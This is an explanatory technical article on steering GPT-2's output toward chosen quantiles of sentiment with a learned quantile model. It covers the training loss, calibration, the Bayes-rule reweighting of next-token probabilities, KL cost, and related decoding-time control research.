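# Steering language-model text toward chosen quantiles of sentiment, and its link to risk-sensitive choice

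## What does it mean to aim a sentence at a quantile of sentiment?

Quantile-targeted generation guides a language model as it writes so that the finished sentence falls in a chosen part of the range of sentiments it might have had, such as the most negative 5% or the most positive quarter. The method comes from Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan's *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (July 2023). Both worked at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, and Gagne also worked at Hume AI, a New York company whose emotion classifier the study used.

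Gagne and Dayan wanted to study how the emotion of a sentence changes word by word, for example how "but" turns a friendly opening around in "I'd love to chat, but …". Counting words can show that "but" or "really" occurred, but not how the word changed the range of likely endings at that point. They also wanted to write new sentences at a set strength of sentiment. Both aims require an estimate, partway through a sentence, of how it may turn out. A small network, the quantile model, provides this estimate. Gagne and Dayan trained one such network for valence, which is how negative or positive a text is, and others for determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety.

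### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is usually smaller than a word and larger than a single character. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at around 100,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random from those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. After "I think this is", the candidates include "the", "going", "just", "wrong" and "great", and the sentence continues differently depending on which is drawn. The user's opening text is called the prompt, and the prompt plus everything written so far is called the prefix.

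The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For example, three successive tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.01. So a model that computes only next-token probabilities also defines a probability for every sentence that could follow the prompt.

To compute next-word probabilities, the model first turns the prefix into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as "the model's internal representation of the input". Krishnamurthy and colleagues give its usual length as 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. Gagne and Dayan's base model, meaning the model whose next-word probabilities the method adjusts, was the large version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has a hidden state of 1,280 numbers per token. GPT-2 was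 already old in 2023, but they picked it because it was available and cheap to run.

People control what a language model writes in several ways. Prompting means wording the input to make the wanted kind of continuation more likely. Finetuning means training an existing model further, on new examples or against a new score, which changes its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The score often comes from a reward model, a network that assigns a single number to a text. Decoding-time control leaves the parameters alone and intervenes while the model is writing, typically by changing the probabilities of the next token. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for decoding-time control, which is that finetuning is costly and developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the base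 model changes. Gagne and Dayan's method is a form of decoding-time control. It uses a multiplier to raise or lower each candidate token's share of the probability, without changing GPT-2 itself.

### Scoring a finished sentence

Identifying the most negative 5% of sentences requires a number for each sentence. Gagne and Dayan got theirs from a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues built this classifier in *TweetEval* (2020). They added a layer that reduces the output of RoBERTa's last layer to one number per label, then finetuned the whole network on tweets. The classifier returns the probabilities that a text is negative, neutral or positive.

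Gagne and Dayan combined these into a single end score, from −1 to 1, by subtracting the negative probability from the positive one. *ChatGPT in education* (2023), a study of tweets about the chatbot, includes some outputs of a later version of the same classifier. One tweet received 0.826 for negative, 0.166 for neutral and 0.008 for positive, which gives an end score of −0.818. Another received 0.094, 0.536 and 0.370, so its end score would be 0.276.

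The classifier was trained to predict which label a human rater would choose, so its score reflects the probability of a label rather than the strength of the sentiment. A score of −0.98 means that a negative label is nearly certain, but the sentence may be only mildly negative. Gagne and Dayan list this among their limitations, and their own samples show it. "I am pleased to announce the first public release of the Python v3" scores 0.99, as high as much more rapturous sentences about school and children. A score near 0 can mean either that a sentence is flat and factual or that the classifier rates it as equally likely to be positive or negative.

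### One prefix, many endings

An unfinished sentence has a range of possible end scores, depending on how the model completes it. Given the prompt "My kids", unsteered GPT-2 produced both "My kids love it! It gives all weeknight meals an added taste", which scored 0.99, and "My kids' education is not going to get fixed until we fix this problem", which scored −0.91. If the model completed the prompt a thousand times and the classifier scored every result, the scores would approximate the distribution of end scores for that prompt.

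The average of that distribution does not show how widely the scores are spread. Take two invented prefixes, "The next train leaves at" and "I opened the letter and felt". Suppose that the train sentence's end scores are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05. The letter is equally likely to bring bad or good news, so half of its scores are spread evenly from −0.95 to −0.85 and the other half from 0.85 to 0.95. Both prefixes have a mean end score of 0.

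The cumulative probability at a given score is the share of outcomes at or below it. At a score of −0.5, it is 0 for the train prefix, since no ending is that negative, and 0.5 for the letter prefix. A quantile is the reverse, the score below which a given share of outcomes falls. For the letter prefix, 5% of all outcomes is one tenth of the negative cluster, so the 5% quantile lies one tenth of the way up the cluster from −0.95, at −0.94. The same calculation for the train prefix gives −0.045.

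| Prefix | Mean | 5% quantile | 25% quantile | 75% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next train leaves at | 0 | −0.045 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| I opened the letter and felt | 0 | −0.94 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The outcomes below a low quantile form the lower tail, and those above a high quantile form the upper tail. In the lower 5% tail, the letter sentences average −0.945 and the train sentences −0.0475. (Finance calls the average outcome within the worst share of cases conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and Gagne and Dayan relate their method to risk-sensitive choice.)

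A value function, which predicts only the expected final score from a prefix, would return 0 for both prefixes and so could not distinguish them. The expected value is enough when the outcome is yes or no. Einbinder and colleagues work with responses that are either safe or unsafe, so the expected value is the probability of a safe response, which fixes the whole distribution. Sentiment comes in degrees, so two prefixes can have the same mean but different distributions. Real prefixes do behave like the letter. Gagne and Dayan searched real sentences for the points where the predicted range of endings was widest, and found phrases such as "It makes me …" and "I am so …", after which a judgement is clearly coming but its direction is still open.

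### Below the quantile, not on it

The method starts from the prompt's distribution of end scores. The user picks a risk level (α), the share of outcomes that should count as the tail. To produce negative text with α at 0.05, the method fixes the prompt's 5% quantile as a threshold and tries to sample sentences whose end scores fall below it. For positive text, it reverses the sign of the scores, so the same α targets sentences above the 95% quantile. An α of 1 keeps the whole distribution, which is equivalent to using the unsteered model.

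"Targeting a quantile" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase, because the quantile is the edge of a region, not an exact score to hit, such as −0.94. Any sentence beyond the edge qualifies, however extreme. With α at 0.5, a mildly gloomy sentence just under the median qualifies, and so does a furious one. Someone who wanted only mild gloom would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, such as the 20% and 30% quantiles, but the published method sets only one limit. The user controls how far into the tail the region begins. Gagne and Dayan note that with α at 0.25, the most extreme sentences were not necessarily more extreme than the unsteered model's, but there were many more of them.

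The threshold also depends on the prompt, so the same α can correspond to very different absolute scores. Gagne and Dayan list the lowest-scoring sentences that unsteered GPT-2 wrote for each of five prompts. The bottom six scored from −0.98 to −0.91 for "My kids" and from −0.76 to −0.55 for "This week is really busy." A sentence in the lowest 5% for the second prompt is therefore negative compared with other sentences that begin the same way.

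In symbols, let p(s) be the base model's probability of writing sentence s after the prompt, and let q be the threshold. The ideal steered distribution p′ is

p′(s) = p(s) / α if the end score of s is at or below q, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by α makes the remaining probabilities sum to one and keeps their ratios the same. If one sentence in the tail was three times as likely as another before steering, it still is afterwards, so the steered text should read like the base model's.

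### How far this moves the model

The usual measure of how much steering has changed a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a natural measure of deviation from the original, and they want to keep it small because excessive steering can distort the output and degrade its quality. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over all outcomes using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical distributions are 0 nats apart.

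In the ideal steered distribution, each sentence that is kept is 1/α times as likely as before, so every logarithm equals ln(1/α), and so does their average. That average is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the lowest half is kept, about 1.39 nats for the lowest quarter, and ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, for the lowest 5%.

Among all distributions that produce only sentences from the tail, p′ has the smallest KL divergence from p. Einbinder and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the choice of a single token. Among all distributions that give zero probability to the forbidden tokens, the closest to the base model in KL divergence is the base model's own distribution with those tokens deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The same argument works for whole sentences. If r is any distribution that produces only sentences from the tail, its KL divergence from p equals its KL divergence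 from p′ plus ln(1/α). The KL divergence from p′ is never negative, and it is zero only when r and p′ are the same.

The KL divergence from the model's normal distribution depends only on α. Aiming at the lowest 5% gives a divergence of 3.0 nats for both the train and letter prefixes, although the average end score drops by less than 0.05 for one and by nearly 0.95 for the other. A large KL divergence is therefore not evidence that the sentiment has moved much. If a prompt's likely endings have a narrow range of sentiment, a user can move the model far from its normal behaviour and still get a sentence with nearly the same sentiment.

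A crude way to sample from exactly this distribution is to have the base model write complete sentences, score each one, and discard those above the threshold. This takes an average of 20 drafts for each sentence kept when α is 0.05, and four when α is 0.25. Gagne and Dayan's method tries to sample from the same distribution in a single draft by adjusting the probabilities at every token, which requires estimating how a sentence will score before it is finished.

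## How can a model predict a sentence's final sentiment before the sentence ends?

Gagne and Dayan collected millions of finished sentences, scored each one with a classifier, and trained the quantile model to predict that score from every prefix of the sentence. For "My kids love this old game", the network makes a prediction after "My", after "My kids", after "My kids love", and so on. The target is always the score of the whole sentence.

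### The sentences and their scores

Most of the sentences came from Reddit posts written between January 2006 and December 2017. The posts are part of SMHD, a research dataset that labels Reddit users by whether they reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Gagne and Dayan trained the network on 2 million sentences and validated it on another 1 million. They also added about 100,000 sentences from other sources, including 60,000 that GPT-2 wrote in response to short prompts such as "I woke up early." They excluded sentences that had fewer than five words or contained colons, brackets or similar punctuation, and truncated the rest at 32 tokens, which shortened about 7% of them. The median sentence length was 15, so a prediction made after one or two words covers about a dozen words still to come.

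GPT-2 wrote only about 2% of these sentences, so the quantile model mainly learned how Reddit users finish their sentences. Steering GPT-2 requires knowing how GPT-2 would finish a sentence, which may be different.

Gagne and Dayan took the valence scores from the RoBERTa classifier. For determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety, they used a classifier from Hume AI, built by finetuning BERT (the language model on which RoBERTa is based) on short Reddit comments that people had rated for emotion. For each of 53 emotions, it gives the probability that a human rater would apply that label.

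### From 1,280 numbers to ten

The quantile model takes as input the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2's last-layer hidden state at the latest token, rather than the words themselves. It is a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Ten outputs then combine the 100 results into ten predicted quantiles, at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A final function maps each output into the range of possible scores, −1 to 1 for valence and 0 to 1 for the emotions. The network has about 130,000 parameters, compared with 774 million in GPT-2 large.

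Ten quantiles are enough to show the rough shape of a distribution. For example, the invented prefix "I opened the letter and felt" has endings that are either very negative or very positive. The correct outputs would rise slowly from −0.94 to −0.86 over the first five quantiles, then jump to 0.86 at the sixth.

A network this small can work only if GPT-2's hidden state already contains most of the relevant information. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that hidden states contain information about text still to come. They trained similar networks with one hidden layer to predict properties of a model's whole answer from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The properties included the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story. The predictions were better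 than chance on all six properties tested, and enlarging the hidden layer stopped improving them before the layer reached 128 units.

### Why unequal penalties produce a quantile

Training needs a loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is squared error, which trains the model to predict the mean. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that developers typically train value functions this way when they finetune language models by reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own output).

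Gagne and Dayan used a quantile loss, in which overestimates and underestimates have different costs. Let y be the end score, q the predicted quantile and α its level. The penalty is

α × (y − q) if the end score is above the prediction, and

(1 − α) × (q − y) if the end score is below it.

For the 25% quantile, predicting too high therefore costs three times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. Suppose a prefix has five equally likely endings, with scores of −0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Their mean is 0. Adding up the penalties over the five endings gives these totals for four possible predictions:

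| Prediction | Quantile loss (α = 0.25) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.125 | 5.49 |
| −0.2 | 0.950 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 1.100 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.175 | 1.49 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean. The quantile loss is lowest at −0.2, which is the 25% quantile because 20% of the endings are below it and 40% are at or below it.

This happens because moving the prediction increases the penalty for endings on one side of it and reduces the penalty for those on the other. Suppose the model is predicting the 5% quantile of 100 equally likely endings, and five of them are below the current prediction. Raising the prediction by 0.01 increases the penalty for those five by 5 × 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0475. It reduces the penalty for the other 95 by 95 × 0.05 × 0.01, which is also 0.0475, so the total penalty doesn't change. If ten endings were below the prediction, lowering it by 0.01 would reduce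 their penalty by 0.095 and increase the penalty for the other 90 by 0.045, so training would keep lowering the prediction until only five endings were below it.

The balance depends on how many endings are on each side, not how far away they are. If the worst of the five endings in the table scored −0.5 instead of −0.9, the mean would rise to 0.08, but the 25% quantile would stay at −0.2.

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero error, where its slope changes abruptly. Training follows this slope to adjust the network's parameters in small steps. Gagne and Dayan smoothed the corner with the Huber function, which replaces the size of the error, |u|, with u²/2 for errors up to a small limit k and with k(|u| − k/2) for larger ones. They set k to 0.001. On a scale two units wide, the rounding affects only errors of a thousandth or less, so the best prediction is still practically a quantile.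 If k were very large, the loss would become a squared error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently, and its minimum is generally not a quantile.

The loss for a sentence is the sum of the penalties for all ten quantiles at every token. A common prefix such as "I think this is" occurs in many training sentences with different scores, and training on those scores moves each predicted quantile towards its correct value. A rare prefix may occur only once, so the network's predictions for it depend on what it has learned from other prefixes with similar hidden states.

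### Training on the end score or on the next prediction

Monte Carlo training uses the sentence's real score as the target at every token. The main alternative, temporal-difference (TD) learning, uses the network's own prediction one token later. Suppose a training sentence begins "I think this is a mistake" and scores −0.97. In Monte Carlo training, the target after "I think this is" is −0.97. In TD(0), the simplest TD method, the target is the set of ten quantiles that the network predicts after "I think this is a". The loss compares each of the ten current quantiles with each of the ten later ones, giving 100 pairs per token. TD(0) uses the real score as the target only at the end of the sentence.

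TD learning's targets may be less noisy than final scores. A score of −0.97 comes from just one of a wide range of possible endings, whereas the prediction after "I think this is a" reflects every similar sentence in the training data. But a bad prediction at one token becomes a bad target for the token before it, and information about the real score moves back through the sentence only one token at a time.

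Gagne and Dayan tried both methods for valence. The largest calibration error was under 1 percentage point with Monte Carlo training and 9 points with TD(0). They speculate that some tokens have lower-quality hidden states and that TD(0) does worse because it must pass information back through every token, including those. Another possible cause is that TD(0) reduces the distribution to ten numbers at every step, so small approximation errors could build up over a sentence.

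Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also got their best results from Monte Carlo targets when predicting how many more tokens a model's answer would run, in *Length Value Model*. They could blend the final outcome with later predictions in any proportion, and the final outcome alone worked best. For both sentiment and length, every finished text gives a true outcome for each of its prefixes, so there is less need to substitute a prediction.

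### How accurate the predictions are

A predicted 25% quantile is calibrated if 25% of real end scores fall below it. Gagne and Dayan checked this on the validation sentences at each position from the first token to the 32nd. For valence, the error was under 1 percentage point even at the start of the sentence. For the four emotions, the largest errors were between 2 and 7 points. An error of 7 points could mean that 32% of scores fell below a predicted 25% quantile. Most sentences score close to 0 for an emotion such as anxiety, so a slight error in the predicted quantile can greatly change the share of scores that fall below it.

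Good calibration alone is weak evidence. A network that ignored the prefix and always returned the quantiles of the whole Reddit collection would also pass the test over all sentences, because 25% of them fall below the collection's 25% quantile.

A stricter test compares the predicted quantiles for a single prefix with the real scores of sentences that begin that way. Gagne and Dayan did this for common prefixes, including "Thank you …", where the scores are heavily skewed, and "This is the …", where they form two groups. For each of the 1,000 most frequent prefixes, they found the largest gap between a predicted quantile and the real one. These gaps averaged 0.1, or a twentieth of the valence scale. The network had therefore learned to use the prefix, though its predictions were less exact for individual prefixes than for all prefixes taken together.

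This test does not work for rare prefixes, which have too few real endings to compare. Gagne and Dayan report that the predictions were sometimes "jumpy" on unusual text. One way to check the prediction for a rare prefix is to have the language model finish it several times and score the results. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for a value function that predicts the probability that a partly written maths solution will end in the right answer. They took 16 solutions, stopped each at nine points and sampled eight continuations from every point.

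The squared error of an ordinary value function was 0.17 in the first third of a solution, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last. Always guessing a probability of 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the value function did worse than a constant guess in the middle third. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when predicting the animal in a story and the correctness of an answer. Their predictions were most accurate near the beginning and end of the text. The quantile model could have the same weakness in mid-sentence, and checking its calibration at each position would not reveal it.

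Manvi and colleagues reduced the errors to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02 by giving the value function up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each with its result, along with the partial solution. The other attempts indicate what a right answer looks like and how the model tends to go wrong. Adding a few finished and scored drafts from the same prompt might similarly improve sentiment prediction, but writing them would use up some of the computation that prediction saves.

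### What happens at "but" and "so"

The predictions also show where in a sentence the likely sentiment changes. Gagne and Dayan compared the median prediction just before the word "but" with the one at "but". In many validation sentences, the prediction switched from positive to negative or from negative to positive. In many others, it moved from neutral to positive or negative, depending on what came before.

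In two of the examples, the predictions had moved close to one extreme before "but", while the 5% or 95% quantile still allowed for a reversal to the other. Gagne and Dayan also checked calibration at "but" separately. The largest error was 1.8 points, so the predictions after the word were accurate overall.

The effect of "but" also differs between emotions. Predicted determination rose after "Some days are really hard, but …", and predicted admiration rose after "Sometimes he isn't very good, but …". Neither phrase raised the other emotion, even though both emotions are positive, so the networks had learned something more specific than a general expectation that good news follows bad.

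Intensifiers instead widen the range of likely endings. Gagne and Dayan measured this width as the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of valence, which can be at most 2. Only 1% of the widths across all words in the validation sentences exceeded 1.5. Of the 46 common intensifiers they looked up, 29 exceeded 1.5 at least once. The largest width was 1.81 for "so" and 1.71 for "extremely".

These maximum values tend to be higher for frequent words, which have more chances to produce an extreme. "So" occurred 62,038 times in the validation sentences and "colossally" once. The averages give a different order, with 0.81 for "extremely", 0.80 for "really" and 0.58 for "so". The low average for "so" is probably due to its other uses, as in "so I went home". The predicted width depends on the context, whereas a simple word count would treat every "so" alike. Gagne and Dayan also found wide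 predictions at colloquial intensifiers such as "honestly" and "seriously".

Zhang and colleagues found similar turning points for length. In solutions to maths problems, the predicted remaining length often rose at words such as "wait", "think" and "try", and fell at "therefore" and "clearly".

A change between two neighbouring tokens is harder to estimate than either prediction, because both predictions contribute errors. Manvi and colleagues' results show how much this can matter when finetuning a language model. They compared training that relied mostly on whether each solution was right with training that relied only on changes in the value function from token to token. With an ordinary value function, switching to token-to-token changes reduced accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 17.3% to 11.5%. With the value function that had other attempts as input, the same switch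 raised accuracy from 16.6% to 29.3%. Gagne and Dayan's calibration test covers the predictions made at the word "but". It does not directly test the size of the jump in a single sentence.

### Which methods predict a distribution?

Much recent work on unfinished text predicts a mean. At each token, Zhang and colleagues' Length Value Model returns a single number for the remaining length, on a compressed scale so that an answer of 30,000 tokens does not outweigh one of 50. If n tokens remain, the target is −(1 − γⁿ), where γ is a constant slightly below 1. The model learns the mean of this target by squared error. Its largest version, with 32 billion parameters, estimated the length of an answer from the prompt alone with an average relative error of 9.8% for maths, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. With 1.5 billion parameters, the errors were 17.0%, 29.0% and 33.0%. Gagne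 and Dayan used only GPT-2 large, so they could not say how much a bigger model would improve sentiment predictions.

As with sentiment, the mean can mislead. If γ = 0.99 and an answer is equally likely to run for another 100 or 500 tokens, the two targets are −0.634 and −0.993, with a mean of −0.814. That mean converts back to about 167 tokens, although the average remaining length is 300 and neither outcome is close to 167.

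Manvi and colleagues' value function also predicts a mean, which is enough for answers that are either right or wrong. Dong and colleagues' networks predict a mean for length and for the number of reasoning steps, and probabilities for categorical properties, such as the animal in a story. Dong and colleagues recorded only one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the model's most probable next token, so the predicted probabilities reflect the network's uncertainty about that answer, not the spread of answers that random sampling would produce.

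Work at the interpretability company Goodfire is more closely related to sentiment, but it measures the emotion of the text so far. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave short stories to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence, they asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. They calculated an expected rating by weighting each possible rating by the probability the model gave it. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped below, and both changes reversed when he rescued them. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes these changes as paths through the model's internal activations.

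Bigelow and colleagues could also predict the ratings from the hidden state when they had not asked the model about emotions. A weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers predicted them with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which supports the idea that emotional information is easy to read from hidden states. However, two stories can be equally sad at their midpoints even if one is very likely to end happily and the other is likely to end badly. A prediction of the end score would distinguish them, but a rating of the story so far does not.

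Some reinforcement-learning methods predict distributions. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) predicts quantiles of future reward at every token, using a smoothed quantile loss like Gagne and Dayan's. Its targets draw on the quantiles predicted at later tokens, as in TD learning. *DFPO* (2026) also calculates its targets quantile by quantile, on the grounds that a single expected value loses information about uncertainty.

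The closest parallel to the quantile model is a study of numerical forecasting. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled the next number 100 times for each. They trained a network to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's hidden state before it had written a digit, using Gagne and Dayan's loss without the smoothing. On artificial series, the range between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles contained about 91% of the samples, against an ideal of 90%. Predicting a number means looking only a few tokens ahead, which is less than predicting a sentence's final sentiment requires, but each prediction could be compared with many sampled numbers.

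Piskorz and colleagues also measured coverage on data unlike the training data. A network trained on a mixture of real-world series achieved 88.5% coverage on new series from the same collections, but 82.1% on collections left out of training. A network trained only on artificial series reached 67.7% on real ones. The quantile model's input also changes during steering, from Reddit users' sentences to GPT-2's, so its calibration on Reddit does not guarantee the same accuracy there.

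## How do the predictions change the choice of each next word?

For each next word, Gagne and Dayan multiply each candidate's probability by the share of its predicted end scores that fall below the threshold. A word that often leads to very negative sentences keeps more of its probability than one that rarely does. The calculation needs only GPT-2's next-word probabilities and the quantile model's predictions for each candidate.

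### The algorithm

To write a sentence from the most negative 5% for a prompt:

1. Run the quantile model on the prompt and take its predicted 5% quantile as the threshold. This number stays the same for the whole sentence.
2. Compute GPT-2's probabilities for the next word and keep only the likely candidates.
3. Add each candidate to the prefix separately and predict the quantiles of the end score.
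4. Estimate the share of each candidate's predicted distribution that is below the threshold.
5. Multiply each candidate's probability by its share, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities sum to one.
6. Sample a word from the new probabilities, add it to the prefix and go back to step 2. Stop at a full stop or at the maximum length of 40 tokens.

Step 2 uses two common filters. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens (here, k = 50), and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p (here, p = 0.95). Gagne and Dayan used them to save time and exclude very rare or odd tokens. As a result, the method targets the tail of the sentiment distribution for text from the filtered GPT-2, and a strongly negative token that ranks 51st in probability can't be chosen at that step.

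Step 4 requires interpolation because the quantile model returns only ten quantiles. Suppose the threshold is −0.6 and a candidate's 15% and 25% quantiles are −0.8 and −0.4. The threshold is halfway between them, so the estimated share of the candidate's predicted distribution below the threshold is 0.20. A candidate gets a weight of 0 if its whole predicted distribution is above the threshold, and 1 if all of it is below.

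Step 3 takes the most computation because the quantile model needs a hidden state for each candidate, which means GPT-2 has to process up to 50 candidates for every word it writes. When α is 0.05, one steered draft can take more computation than generating the 20 unsteered drafts that the discarding method needs on average, although those drafts also have to be scored.

Word-by-word steering has a much larger advantage when the target is very rare. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where the target is any string without a c. Only about one draft in 3,300 meets this target when strings are 20 letters long, but a word-by-word sampler can choose between a and b each time. A quantile target does not become rarer as sentences get longer, so the number of drafts needed stays the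 same.

### An example with three words

Suppose a prompt has only three possible next words:

| Word | Base probability | Share below threshold | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The products sum to 0.10, so α is 0.10. If the base model wrote 1,000 sentences, about 500 would begin with A, and 10 of those would end below the threshold. Another 300 would begin with B, with 30 below the threshold, and 200 with C, with 60 below it. The new probabilities are each word's share of these 100 tail sentences, which is 10% for A, 30% for B and 60% for C.

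Because the weights are never greater than 1, only rescaling, which divides everything by the average share, can raise a probability. B's share equals the average, so its probability stays at 0.3. At the first word, the largest possible increase is a factor of 1/α, or 20 when α is 0.05.

With perfect predictions, the average share of the candidates, weighted by their base probabilities, equals the share of the current prefix. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Einbinder and colleagues use the same property for the probability that a response will be safe, but they point out that a learned estimate may not have it. If the products in the example summed to 0.15, the predictions for the prompt and for the three words would be inconsistent. The rescaling would hide this, because it makes the new probabilities sum to one regardless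 of the total.

One weakness of using ten quantiles is that the lowest is the 5% quantile, so the quantile model can't distinguish between shares from 0 to 0.05. When α is 0.05, the average share at the first word is also 0.05, so many candidates' shares are likely to fall in this range. In the example, treating A's share of 0.02 as 0 would remove A and change the probabilities of B and C to 0.33 and 0.67.

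Because the weights depend on how the sentence is likely to end, they can favour words that are not emotional themselves. In Gagne and Dayan's samples, the method raised the probability of "test results" when the target was anxiety, and "but" was important in producing the positive emotions. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, saw similar planning in poetry. Their system had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" came on the tenth.

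### Why the rule gives the right probabilities

Let T be the event that the finished sentence's end score is at or below the threshold. For any prefix x, the share below the threshold is the probability of T given x. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next word is w, given both the prefix and the fact that the sentence will end in the tail:

P(w | x, T) = P(w | x) × P(T | x, w) / P(T | x)

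The first factor on the right is the base model's probability for w, and the second is the share for the prefix with w added. The denominator is the share for the current prefix, which is the same for every candidate, so rescaling cancels it. Multiplying each candidate's base probability by its share and rescaling therefore gives exactly the next-word probabilities among the base model's own tail sentences at that point.

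Yang and Klein had already used this rule for yes-or-no properties of the finished text, such as whether a translation is formal. They trained a classifier to predict the property from a prefix and multiplied its output by the base model's probabilities, keeping the top 200 tokens at each step. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the same proof for text that must follow a formal grammar, and identifies the rule as a Doob h-transform, the standard way to condition a random process on a future event. Gagne and Dayan add the quantile model, which estimates the share below any threshold. Their threshold changes with the prompt and α, whereas a yes-or-no classifier learns one fixed definition of success.

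A simpler rule would remove only the words that make the target impossible to reach, and leave the proportions of the others unchanged. Software that makes language models follow a grammar commonly works this way. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that this matches true conditioning only when the target is equally likely after every remaining word. In the three-word example, every word can still lead to the tail, so the simpler rule would change nothing at the first step. Half of the sentences would begin with A, although only a tenth of the real tail sentences do. The rule would then force the sentences that begin with A into one of its few very negative endings.

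### From single words to whole sentences

Suppose the sampler chooses C, then E, then F, which ends the sentence below the threshold. The invented probabilities for E and F are 0.4 and 0.6.

| Word chosen | Base probability | Share before | Share after | Factor | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |

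Each factor is the share after the word divided by the share before it. The base model writes this sentence with a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.048. The steered probability is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.48, ten times as high.

The same factor applies to every sentence in the tail, because the intermediate shares cancel. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares after each word, the product of the factors is

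(h₁ / α) × (h₂ / h₁) × … × (hₙ / hₙ₋₁) = hₙ / α

Once the sentence is finished, its score is known, so hₙ is 1 if the score is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. A sentence in the tail therefore becomes 1/α times as likely, and every other sentence becomes impossible. The result is the ideal steered distribution p′, so perfect predictions would give exact samples from the base model's lower tail. The match also holds for unfinished sentences. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proves for a general class of targets that weighting by the expected future outcome gives the right distribution over prefixes at every length.

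The KL cost is ln(1/α), which is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, in this example. Only part of it comes from the first word. Comparing the new and old probabilities of A, B and C gives

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.50 nats

The other 1.8 nats come, on average, from later words, because even after C an unsteered sentence has a 70% chance of ending above the threshold. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, relate the total to how many drafts must be discarded. The total is minus the logarithm of the proportion of drafts that pass, so a target that moves the model further also requires more drafts.

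Perfect predictions are not always possible, even in principle. Kim and colleagues prove that for some language models and constraints, no efficient word-by-word model can sample exactly from the conditioned distribution. They consider a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. To choose the words of the puzzle with the right probabilities, the sampler would have to determine which puzzles have a solution. The proof relies on the widely held assumption that some puzzles have solutions that can be checked efficiently but not found efficiently (P ≠ NP). In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) define the same kind of target, a language model restricted to outputs that score below a threshold, and call exact sampling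 from it generally intractable. The sentiment of a short sentence is probably much easier to predict than the answer to a hard puzzle, but the quantile model is still an approximation.

### The upper tail, avoidance and bands

The Bayes argument works for any event that is true or false of the finished sentence, so the same predictions can steer text toward several targets. To generate positive text, Gagne and Dayan multiply the predicted quantiles by −1 and apply the same rule.

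They also suggest avoiding the lower tail, for example to reduce toxic content, by weighting each word by one minus its share, but leave this to future work. In the three-word example, the weights would be 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70. The products sum to 0.90, and the new probabilities are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Avoidance changes the base model's distribution much less than targeting does. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, because 90% of the base model's sentences already fall outside the tail.

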